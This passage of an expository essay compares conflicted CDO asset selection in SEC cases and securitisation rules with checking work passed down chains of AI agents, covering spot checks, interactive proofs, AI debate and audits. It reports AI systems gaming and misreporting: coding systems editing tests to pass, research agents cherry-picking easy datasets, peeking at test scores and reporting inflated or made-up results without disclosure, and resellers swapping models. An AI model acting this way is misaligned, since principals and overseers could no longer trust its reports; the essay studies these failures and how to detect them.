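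Goldman settled in July 2010 for $550 million. According to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010), the bank neither admitted nor denied the charges. But it acknowledged that it had made a mistake by naming ACA as the selector without disclosing Paulson's role and opposing interests. A civil jury found Tourre liable for fraud in 2013.

It is hard to say how much Paulson's choices cost the buyers. By January 2008, rating agencies had downgraded 99% of the 90 bonds, but nearly all BBB-rated subprime bonds from that period failed, so a list drawn at random would probably have ruined investors too. The SEC did not compare the 90 bonds with similar ones in its complaint. Paulson's involvement may have mattered more as a warning, because a buyer who knew about it would have learned that a well-informed investor was betting heavily against the deal. The SEC alleged that IKB would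 not have invested if it had known.

### Squared and Class V

Similar things happened with resecuritizations. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted 36 CDO-squareds sold by banks in 2005, 48 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. Two of the 2007 deals led to major SEC cases.

J.P. Morgan sold one of them, Squared CDO 2007-1, whose assets were mostly credit default swaps on tranches of other CDOs. The marketing materials named an investment adviser, GSC, as the selector of the assets. According to the SEC's litigation release of June 2011, the hedge fund Magnetar had played a significant part in choosing the assets and had bet against about $600 million of them, more than half the portfolio. Magnetar had invested $8.9 million in the deal, according to the SEC's press release of the same day, so its bet against the assets was about 67 times its investment.

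One J.P. Morgan employee wrote that Magnetar "wants to print as many deals as possible before everything completely falls apart". At the time, Edward Steffelin, who led GSC's selection team, was looking for a job at Magnetar.

ProPublica's *SEC Investigating Deal Between JPMorgan and Hedge Fund Magnetar* reported that the 294-page prospectus did warn in general terms that some investors, or the manager, might have conflicting investments. Magnetar has maintained that it did not have the final say over the assets in its CDOs, and that its strategy would have made money whether house prices rose or fell.

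Citigroup itself bet against assets in Class V Funding III, its $1 billion CDO-squared. According to the SEC's complaint of October 2011, Citigroup approached Credit Suisse Alternative Capital (CSAC) in October 2006 about managing the deal. A few days later, a Citigroup trading desk listed 21 CDOs it wanted to bet against. The desk soon added four more, and Citigroup sent CSAC all 25 names. Brian Stoker, who structured the deal, told his supervisor that the deal was the head trader's own trade and added "don't tell CSAC". He noted that CSAC had accepted the terms "even though they don't get to pick the assets".

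In December 2006, CSAC sent Citigroup a list of 127 CDOs that it knew. Citigroup picked 25 of them to bet against, including 16 from Citigroup's own original list, and CSAC agreed within an hour to put them in the portfolio. All 25 were mezzanine CDOs, meaning they consisted mainly of BBB-rated subprime bonds, and 24 of them dated from 2006. Citigroup later doubled the bet to $500 million, half the portfolio, with almost no investment on the other side to offset it. The offering circular described the portfolio as CSAC's selection at least six times.

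The complaint contains enough detail for a rough test of whether Citigroup picked worse assets. By late July 2007, rating agencies had put 14 of the 58 assets on watch for a possible downgrade. These included 11 of Citigroup's 25 picks (44%) and 3 of the other 33 assets (9%). If the agencies had chosen the 14 at random, they would have included at least 11 of Citigroup's picks about once in 370 times. The picks also did worse than the 102 CDOs on CSAC's list that Citigroup passed over.

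Citigroup's picks were worse than CSAC's, and part of the reason was visible to anyone. Citigroup had concentrated on recent mezzanine CDOs, while CSAC's list was more varied. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Citigroup knew something about the assets that nobody else could have found out.

Some outsiders noticed problems with the portfolio. An experienced trader called it "possibly the best short EVER!" and a CDO manager called it "horrible". One prospective buyer asked why CSAC had chosen several static CDOs, which nobody would manage after the sale. Citigroup had picked every static CDO this buyer had seen. After the call, a Citigroup employee wrote that CSAC could "come up with some stories" for some of them but not all. One investor that bought wrote in an internal memo that it was "not 100% comfortable" with the selection, but it trusted CSAC's record.

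Class V defaulted on 19 November 2007, less than nine months after the sale. The complaint puts the share of Class V's assets downgraded by early November at 83% in one paragraph and 33.4% in another. Citigroup made at least $160 million from fees and its bet.

The table compares the three settlements with investors' losses.

| Deal | Investors' losses | Settlement | Amount for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
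| Abacus | Over $1 billion | $550 million | $250 million |
| Squared | Nearly all of about $150 million in mezzanine notes | $153.6 million | $125.9 million |
| Class V | Several hundred million dollars | $285 million | Over $288 million, including payments by the Credit Suisse side |

J.P. Morgan and Citigroup also settled without admitting or denying the charges. Stoker went to trial, and a jury found him not liable in July 2012, according to an update to the SEC's announcement of the Citigroup settlement (2011). The SEC's page for harmed investors (2022) shows that a court did not approve the plan for distributing the Class V money to investors until August 2019, nearly twelve years after the default.

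### Timberwolf's layers

Goldman took a substantial part of the bet against its own Timberwolf, another CDO-squared from 2007, while selling it to clients, and did not tell them about the bet, according to the Senate subcommittee. In February 2007, the Goldman executive Thomas Montag asked "how big and how dangerous" Timberwolf and a second CDO-squared were. Daniel Sparks, who ran the mortgage department, replied, "Roughly 2bb, and they are the deals to worry about." A month later, Goldman sold a $300 million portion of Timberwolf to hedge funds run by Bear Stearns, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Greywolf, Timberwolf, Blackwolf* recounts, and then quickly began to mark down its value.

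A buyer who wanted to trace Timberwolf's payments back to homeowners had to go through three rounds of pooling:

1. Banks pooled home loans and divided the payments into mortgage bonds.
2. CDOs pooled those bonds and divided the payments into tranches.
3. Timberwolf pooled tranches of such CDOs and divided the payments again.

The other deals allow a rough estimate of how many bonds a CDO-squared could depend on. Suppose it holds tranches of 58 CDOs, the number of assets in Class V, and each CDO depends on 90 bonds, the number in Abacus. It would then depend on 58 × 90 = 5,220 bonds, counting repeats. The number of different bonds would be smaller, because the same ones appeared in many CDOs. Each bond usually depended on thousands of mortgages.

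A laptop could compare all 1,653 pairs of the 58 CDOs in well under a second, but obtaining the lists and valuing thousands of bonds would have taken far more work. Even a buyer who had done all of it would not have discovered that Goldman was betting against the deal.

### What the buyers were missing

The buyers of Abacus, Squared and Class V did not know who had influenced the choice of assets or what that party stood to gain. The sellers could have disclosed this in one sentence of the sales documents. Buyers could not have computed it from the list of assets, although a careful analyst might have noticed that the bonds in Abacus came disproportionately from certain states.

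Buyers in the Princeton model already know that the seller may cheat, but they cannot find the cluster planted across the many CDOs that one bank has formed. The SEC's cases each concern a single pool, and choosing bad assets for a whole pool leaves no such cluster. Citigroup, for example, chose from existing CDOs and could not rearrange the bonds inside them.

The cases therefore mostly do not address the computational argument. They also suggest why a dishonest seller might not bother with a planted cluster, which takes some skill to design and has to escape every known test. A misleading statement about who had selected the assets was much easier to produce and was enough to deceive buyers.

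The records support two of the argument's premises. The people who arranged these deals had firm views about which assets would fail and used their influence over the contents to profit from those views. Buyers also relied heavily on a trusted name instead of their own analysis. But this reliance doesn't show that the analysis was infeasible. A Paulson employee wrote in January 2007 that ordinary investors had "neither the analytical tools nor the institutional framework" to act on news available everywhere. Paulson had done the analysis, so the obstacle was closer to the cost of analysis that Hardie and MacKenzie describe than to a limit on computation.

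### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Investigators learned about the selection from emails, internal memos and lists that the parties sent one another. None of the three SEC cases depended on a statistical study of how a bank distributed assets among its CDOs. A seller who planted a cluster and wrote nothing down would have left investigators little to find, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence that nobody did it.

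The SEC also focused its investigation on products from late 2006 and early 2007, as it said when announcing the Abacus charges in *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (April 2010). Betting against subprime mortgages had become popular by then, so deals with an undisclosed party betting against them were probably more common than in earlier years.

Even in that period, the cases cover a small part of the market. Magnetar helped create more than $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Senate Investigation Gives New Details on Magnetar*. Squared made up at most about 3% of that, because the $600 million Magnetar bet against was over half of Squared's portfolio. The other deals may have involved less misconduct, or they may just have been harder to prosecute.

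The evidence is also one-sided because the banks settled, so no court tested most of the SEC's allegations against them. The two employees who went to trial, one from Goldman and one from Citigroup, got opposite verdicts.

Some broader evidence, however, suggests that banks often influenced the choice of assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission surveyed CDO managers and concluded that they were more open to the banks' wishes than they had been three or four years earlier. Competition had cut the managers' pay. One manager, Wing Chau, reported that fees on mezzanine CDOs fell by half over time, and managers could make up the difference only by doing more deals. Since managers, banks and rating agencies all earned fees on the volume they sold, a manager who turned down a bank's list of assets risked losing income. Such influence is not fraud in itself, and a bank could have used it simply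 to get a deal finished.

### The American rule on conflicts of interest

Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered the SEC to ban certain conflicts of interest in securitizations. The SEC proposed a rule in 2011 but shelved it because the response was so negative, according to Alston & Bird's *New SEC Rule 192 Prohibition Against Conflicts* (2024). The SEC adopted a new version, Rule 192, on 27 November 2023.

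The rule applies to the firms that organise a deal or first sell it, and to some of their affiliates. It bars them from "conflicted transactions", such as selling the security short, buying a credit default swap on it, or making an equivalent bet. The ban begins when a firm agrees to take part in the deal and ends one year after the first sale closes. It covers synthetic securities such as Abacus. FindKnowDo's *SEC Prohibits "Securitization Participants" with Conflicts of Interest Engaging in ABS Transactions* lists three exceptions: hedging that reduces a firm's existing risks, commitments to provide liquidity, and genuine market-making, in which a dealer stands ready to buy from and sell to its customers.

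In March 2025, industry groups asked the SEC to reconsider and delay the rule, in a letter that the trade association SIFMA published as *Industry Concerns about Compliance with Rule 192* (2025). On 16 May, the SEC's staff sent SIFMA a no-action letter, a statement that the staff will not recommend enforcement against the conduct it describes. Figg (2025) discusses this letter in *Parsing The SEC's No-Action Letter On Rule 192 Compliance*. New deals had to comply with the rule from 9 June 2025.

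A supervisor can enforce Rule 192 without judging the assets, but needs to know who took part in the deal and what positions they held during the period the ban covers. For Class V, the main step would be to take Citigroup's $500 million bet against the assets and subtract the roughly $10 million it held on the other side, leaving a net bet of about $490 million.

It is harder to tell a hedge from a bet, because the difference depends on everything else the firm owns. In December 2006, for example, Goldman's chief financial officer told the mortgage department to offset the risk on its holdings, which is ordinary hedging. The department then built up multibillion-dollar bets that the market would fall. A supervisor would have to compare each position every day with the holdings it was supposed to protect, and decide when the hedge had grown too large.

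Rule 192 also has gaps. It covers an outside hedge fund that helps choose the assets only if the fund counts as one of the organisers, for example as a sponsor. The seller in the Princeton model could also plant a cluster without breaking the rule, because that seller profits by selling securities for more than they are worth and needs no separate bet against them. Ordinary fraud law might still apply.

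### The European rules on selection and resecuritization

Article 6(2) of the European Union's Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since 2019, forbids the original owner of the assets to select them with the aim of making buyers' losses higher than the losses on comparable assets that it keeps. The comparison covers the life of the deal, up to four years. If a supervisor finds evidence of a breach, it must compare the two groups of assets. It can impose a penalty if the assets sold did significantly worse and the seller intended this. A bank may still sell riskier loans than usual if it clearly tells investors that they are riskier.

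The computation is a standard statistical test. Suppose a bank sold 1,000 loans, of which 60 defaulted, and kept 1,000 comparable loans, of which 40 defaulted. If loans default independently, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. If the bank had sold 200 loans and kept 200, with the same default rates, chance would produce such a gap about one time in three, and the supervisor could conclude very little. The test is even weaker if loans tend to default together.

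The supervisor's main difficulties are deciding which loans are comparable and proving intent, rather than doing the arithmetic. Statistical studies of securities inside and outside CDOs had the same problem with comparability. Matching loans on too few characteristics makes innocent differences look like cheating, but matching them on every characteristic the bank used to pick the bad ones hides the cheating. Proving intent will probably require emails like those that exposed Abacus.

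Article 6(2) would not have fitted Abacus well, because a hedge fund had helped choose the bonds and Goldman was not selling them from its own holdings. It also does little to control which CDOs a bank puts its lemons in, because moving them between CDOs does not change which loans the bank has sold. If a bank sells all its loans, the supervisor has no retained loans to compare them with.

Article 8 bans resecuritization, except for older deals and a few cases that need a supervisor's permission, such as winding up a failing bank. Enforcing the ban takes one pass through the list of assets to check whether any is itself a tranche. Class V and Timberwolf would both have failed this check at the first entry.

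This ban is by far the easiest of the three rules to enforce, and it removes the second layer of pooling that the CDO-squared theorems depend on. But investors lose the safer securities that a second round of pooling can sometimes create. The ban also does not cover single-layer CDOs, the subject of the Princeton group's first results.

The EU is now revising the regulation, mainly to make securitization cheaper. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would have investors focus on the features that can materially affect a deal's performance, without requiring more generic checks. Negotiators from the Council and the European Parliament first met on 17 June 2026 and saw possible agreement on easing these checks, according to Agence Europe's *EU co-legislators hold first interinstitutional negotiations on revision of EU securitisation framework* (2026).

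At a second meeting on 7 July, they also discussed waiving some duties for deals with a large enough guarantee, as Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026) reports. One of these is the duty to keep part of the risk, which resembles DeMarzo's remedy. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until 31 December 2026, hoped to finish the negotiations by then. They were still under way after the most recent activity on 21 October, according to BILL's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2017/2402 on securitisation*, an automated tracker of legislation. Any agreement would still need formal adoption to become law.

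## Theory of checking work passed down a chain of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It can hand parts of the task to other agents, which may do the same, forming a delegation chain. The principal, the person or organisation at the top, often sees only the final report.

Suppose a company asks an agent whether a chemical is safe for food packaging. The agent splits 1,000 studies among 50 sub-agents, twenty each, and combines their summaries into a report that recommends for or against using it. The table compares this arrangement with a CDO.

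| CDO market | Delegation chain |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Principal |
| Seller | First agent |
| Loan | One result from a sub-agent |
| Asset class | All the results from one sub-agent |
| Lemon | A result that the first agent knows to be bad and the principal cannot tell from a good one |
| Tranche | The final report, which can survive some bad results |
| CDO-squared | A report built from other agents' reports |

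### How far the comparison holds

The Princeton proof needs a seller who knows which assets are bad and gains when buyers lose. The first agent in a chain may well know which results are weak, because it sees failed attempts that the report leaves out, but it is less clear that the agent gains anything by using weak results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that most present-day agents have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change once agents act for many different people and companies. It also says that training can reward agents for the wrong thing. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding systems that edit the tests so that their programs always pass.

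The payoff must also change abruptly at a threshold. The recommendation about the chemical meets this condition if it depends on whether most of the studies found harm. A collection of 1,000 summaries doesn't, because each bad summary does only its own damage, like a bad loan sold on its own.

Most chains lack the many overlapping bundles that the dishonest seller needs. A bank with a single pool has no choice about where its lemons go, and neither does an agent that writes one conclusion from all 1,000 results. An agent has a choice if its report contains hundreds of conclusions, each based on a different selection of results. But a report with 1,000 conclusions would be no bigger than the earlier portfolio of 1,000 CDOs, where fairly simple searches find most clusters that do much harm. A provider that writes reports for thousands of clients could produce a larger set of conclusions. Each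 client would see only its own report, so it would lack the data to look for a cluster, unlike the Princeton buyers.

The argument also assumes that honest bundles look random. An honest agent picks results for their relevance, so studies of the same property end up under the same conclusion. These innocent clusters could hide a deliberate one, as they can in real loan pools. Chains that divide up interchangeable work, such as labelling a million photographs, are closer to random.

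A principal can often check a sub-agent's work by having a study read again, whereas nobody can find out today whether a mortgage in a CDO will default in three years. The principal can also decide in advance which sub-agent does what, much as using certified pools prevents a seller from choosing how to assign the assets.

No theorem appears to extend the result of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* to chains of AI agents, so the link is an analogy. Such a theorem would need a precise model of how honest agents choose and combine results.

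### Knowing where a result came from

Some formal work on chains studies provenance, the record of who produced what. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) shows that if one agent in a chain is unverified, nobody can trace the output of any later agent back to the human at the start, even if the later agents pass their own checks. Signed messages do not solve this, because a signature proves who sent a result but not how the sender computed it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signed records of what each agent released and who authorised it. These records would help investigators after an incident, but they cannot establish that an output was harmless.

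The signer may also have an interest in the result. In the system Prakash (2026) describes in *AIP*, the agent that did the work signs its own completion report by default. Prakash warns that relying on agents' own claims about their quality leads to choosing the worst agents. That would be a version of Akerlof's lemons problem, though the evidence comes from Prakash's own earlier work.

Longer chains make checking less direct. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if A hires B and B hires C, A usually cannot verify C's work and has to check that B checked it. Even with perfect records, A would be in the same position as the buyers in the Princeton model, who have a complete list of the assets but can't tell which are lemons.

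### When spot checks work

If a reviewer can judge each result on its own, random checks are very effective. When a share *p* of the results is bad, *k* random checks miss all the bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 1% are bad, 100 checks miss them all 37% of the time, and 300 checks miss them all only 5% of the time. The number of checks needed is almost the same for ten thousand results as for ten million.

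The number of checks needed depends on how rare the bad results are. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the principal needs about 3,000 checks to get the risk of missing them all down to 5%. Careless reviewers increase that risk. If they recognise a bad result only 70% of the time, 300 checks will find nothing about 12% of the time when 1% of results are bad. The principal must also draw the sample after the agent has handed everything over, or the agent can take special care with the results it knows will be checked.

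Spot checks therefore suit reports whose conclusions would hold even if a few results were bad. If more than 1% of the results would have to be bad to change the recommendation about the chemical, 300 clean checks are good evidence that the recommendation stands.

These checks fail when every result passes on its own and the fault lies in the selection. Li and colleagues describe an AI researcher that calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then picks the most surprising one to analyse. If it tests 200 subgroups in which the chemical has no effect, about ten will appear to show an effect by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The principal could recompute every figure in the published analysis and find no mistake.

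A complete log of the 200 tests would expose this immediately. The fault is more like choosing bad assets for a whole pool, as in the Abacus deal, than like a planted cluster, because the principal lacks information that more computing power would not supply.

Faults can also lie in how the parts fit together. One sub-agent may write code that returns prices with tax included, while another writes code that adds tax to the prices it receives. Each piece meets its own instructions, but customers pay the tax twice. To find such faults, a reviewer has to check combinations of results. 1,000 results form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If only one pair clashes, 300 random checks of pairs have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

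### Interactive proofs

A weak checker can sometimes verify a computation that it could not repeat. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the checker can pick a random vector r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so it passes twenty independent tests less than once in a million. Each test combines all the entries of C, so it can detect a single wrong entry without checking each one separately.

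Interactive proofs, introduced in 1985, extend this idea to an exchange between a verifier and a powerful prover that may lie. The verifier asks random questions and almost always rejects a false claim. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in PSPACE this way. Related methods, which produce very short proofs that a computation was done correctly, are already widely used.

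These methods turn the computation into equations, so they need an exact description of every step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this is a problem for AI oversight, where some steps ask for a person's judgement. It cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can cover all computations with such steps. If the outcome depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

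Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if a small share of wrong answers would not change the outcome. If the outcome can tolerate 1% wrong answers, a false outcome means that more than 1% are wrong, so a few hundred random checks will probably find a wrong answer. The verifier also has to know that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore commits to its questions and answers at the start by sending checksums, which are short codes computed from them. It then has to prove that the questions the verifier examines follow from the agreed procedure. This would stop an agent from testing 200 subgroups and reporting one, but only if the principal had fixed the procedure beforehand.

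The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage needs human judgement. It fits this condition badly, because a single bad clause can ruin the client. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more tolerant of error by asking several people and taking the majority view. That would correct reviewers' mistakes, but it would not make the client any less vulnerable to a bad clause.

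### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's result, this still holds when some steps are human judgements.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest.

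*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may need to read very little to check a computation made of yes-or-no operations with two inputs each. If there are about a million operations, one debater writes down the result of each, and the other names one it considers wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge then reads three more bits, the claimed result and its two inputs, and checks that operation.

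Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, of which at least one is truthful. In a delegation chain, a checker built on the same model as the first agent may make the same mistakes.

Debate also requires the honest side to find the error. A rival bank could help a CDO buyer by pointing to a planted cluster, but if the hardness assumption is correct, the bank cannot feasibly find one either.

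### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a similar difficulty in 2020, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In experiments where people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

Suppose, for example, that *x* is the product of two large primes and a debater claims that *x* is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root of *x*, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that *x* is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the false claim in every round would amount to factoring *x*, which is infeasible. The opponent can only pick a range at random, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. After ten rounds,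 the opponent has a one in ten billion chance of having picked the range that contains the factor every time.

A more general trick uses logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent may not know which. The debater can split each statement again in the same way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

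The judge cannot reject every argument that might hide such a flaw, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Whether an argument is honest or hides a flaw, almost any step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

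Obfuscated arguments resemble planted clusters because all the evidence is visible, but finding the fault takes too much computation. However, the debaters in the factoring example know that some claim is false and just don't know which one, while the buyer of a CDO doesn't know whether the seller cheated. The dishonest debater also doesn't need to know where the error is, whereas a bank has to know which assets are lemons.

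### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimate is, provided that the prover was right about whether it was too high or too low.

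Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

According to the theorem, whatever a dishonest prover does, some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average reward below what an honest prover would earn. The computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

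An honest prover can secure its reward if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error rate of at most ε in each subclaim changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If the claim instead needs every one of *q* subclaims to be true, ρ is *q*. (The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the main theorem.)

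An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose. Its position is similar to that of the honest bank that cannot prove it didn't cherry-pick the assets in its pools.

For this reason, Barnes was not persuaded that the new protocol solves the original problem. Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Her concern had always been how to tell a fragile honest argument from a dishonest one, and the protocol rejects both. She had some hope that debaters could usually find a stable argument, perhaps by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so nobody knows how often it would arise in practice.

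Training AI systems to debate this way may also be difficult. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports training language models with one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about long texts. The estimators did not reliably improve, and the provers barely changed their behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. They deny that scale alone explains it, but they have little evidence for this denial because they tested only small models in short debates. They also did not test obfuscated arguments.

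### What each layer costs

Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can then win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or it can pick a subclaim at random and continue. The opponent uses the structure of the argument to calculate the probability of picking each subclaim, so it doesn't need to know which one is false.

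In the published-studies example, a liar who claims that two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion has misreported at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting studies, so checking one of them at random catches the lie at least 25% of the time. The new rule excludes arguments such as the claim that 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, where a single false report may be enough to change the result and the opponent might have to check all 50.

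The guaranteed chance of catching a lie is 1/ρ for one layer and 1/ρ*^d* for *d* layers. The table shows these chances when ρ is 4.

| Layers | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 5 | 0.1% | about 3,070 |

This still takes far less work than checking everything. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, there are about 9.5 billion claims five layers down.

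Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn a person's verdict is to ask. In that case, assuming that the questions at the bottom are all different, the number of questions asked must grow in proportion to ρ*^d*, so extra layers make work harder to check.

Unlike the Princeton result, this limit does not depend on an unproved assumption about computation. It is a limit on the number of questions put to people, so a principal with unlimited computing power would still face it, whereas a CDO buyer with that much power could find the planted cluster.

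### Formal specifications and matters of opinion

A formal specification removes most of these difficulties. If a thousand agents write a mathematical proof and the proof checker Lean accepts it, the theorem is true no matter how they divided the work or what they discarded. The principal only has to check that they proved the theorem it asked for. Software tests give less assurance, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

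Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and settle less exact ones by prover-estimator debate. A proof is as unstable as an argument can be, because one wrong step invalidates it, but a computer can check every step. The question of whether most studies support a claim is more stable, but people have to judge the studies.

That leaves tasks that are fragile and also depend on opinion, such as reviewing a contract with 10,000 clauses. One clause is enough to ruin the contract, but no program can define "ruinous". A lawyer who reads 300 clauses at random has a 3% chance of reading the ruinous one. The principal can pay for a full reading or try to limit the harm any one clause can do, for example with a cap on liability.

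## Experiments and audits of layered AI work

No published experiment appears to test whether an AI agent can hide bad results from its principal the way a bank can hide bad assets among its CDOs. Researchers have measured simpler failures, such as research systems that report their most flattering results, resellers that swap one model for another, and agents that claim to have read files they never opened. In nearly all of these cases, the principal either lacks the information needed to detect the failure or would have to do more checking. None involves a principal who has all the data but cannot feasibly do the computation needed to detect the failure.

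### Research systems that choose their own tests

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the closest parallel to cherry-picking. It tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. The systems had to find a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

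In one experiment, each AI research system had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing its method. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard and had uninformative names. When the instructions listed the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five levels. Without those scores, 18% did. High scores indicate easy datasets, so when it saw them, the system tended to choose tests on which any method would look good. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs, regardless of the list's order. This would let whoever writes the list decide what the system tests, though it isn't cherry-picking by the system.

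Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which results to report. Careful researchers compare methods on training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end, but both systems look at the test scores while choosing. In the experiment, the systems received five candidate experiments with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

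How much cherry-picking exaggerates accuracy depends on the number of results to choose from and the size of the test. Suppose five methods are all 80% accurate and their errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 items, the best of the five will score about 81.5% on average. The exaggeration would be larger with hundreds of methods or a smaller test.

In another experiment, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items wrong labels, so a properly tested method could score only about 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores of 100%. The system had often used a small part of the data or made up its own, and it did not always disclose this in the paper.

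### What auditors catch with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then measured how often an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot such flaws. For each of four flaws, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, first from the paper alone and then with the code and the logs of every step.

| Flaw | Caught from the paper | False alarms from the paper | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
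|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

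The first figure mostly reflects missing information. The researchers planted some of the flaws by editing the code and logs by hand, so the paper may have contained no trace of them. A more capable auditor could not find those flaws in the paper either, though it might do better than 74% with the logs.

Somebody would also have to investigate every warning, including the false alarms. If one project in ten had a flaw, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct, even with the logs. The experiment did not include human auditors or a system that falsified its own logs.

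### Models swapped by a reseller

Many people reach a language model through a relay, a reseller that forwards their requests to the company running the model. The relay decides which model answers, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one.

Some swaps are very hard to detect from text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with quantized copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run. Programs trained to tell the two apart were right 49% to 52% of the time, though the same method distinguishes different models with about 98% accuracy. A statistical test that compares two sets of answers did better on large models. But when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged a swap about 5% of the time, as often as it would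 for an honest provider.

These swaps may also do little harm. The quantized copy of the large model Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.

Cruder swaps are easy to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 unofficial resellers, and tested three of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions in a medical test correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. A customer could detect a gap that wide with a 20-question test and a pass mark of 13, which would give the right verdict about 99% of the time, whether the service was official or not. The obstacle was that customers had not run such a test, much as CDO investors had not paid for analysis.

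In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues, in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They put the same questions to each relay and to the official service. At least one model's accuracy differed significantly from the official service's at seven of the ten cheap relays and at two of the ten others. At one relay, Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% on the official service.

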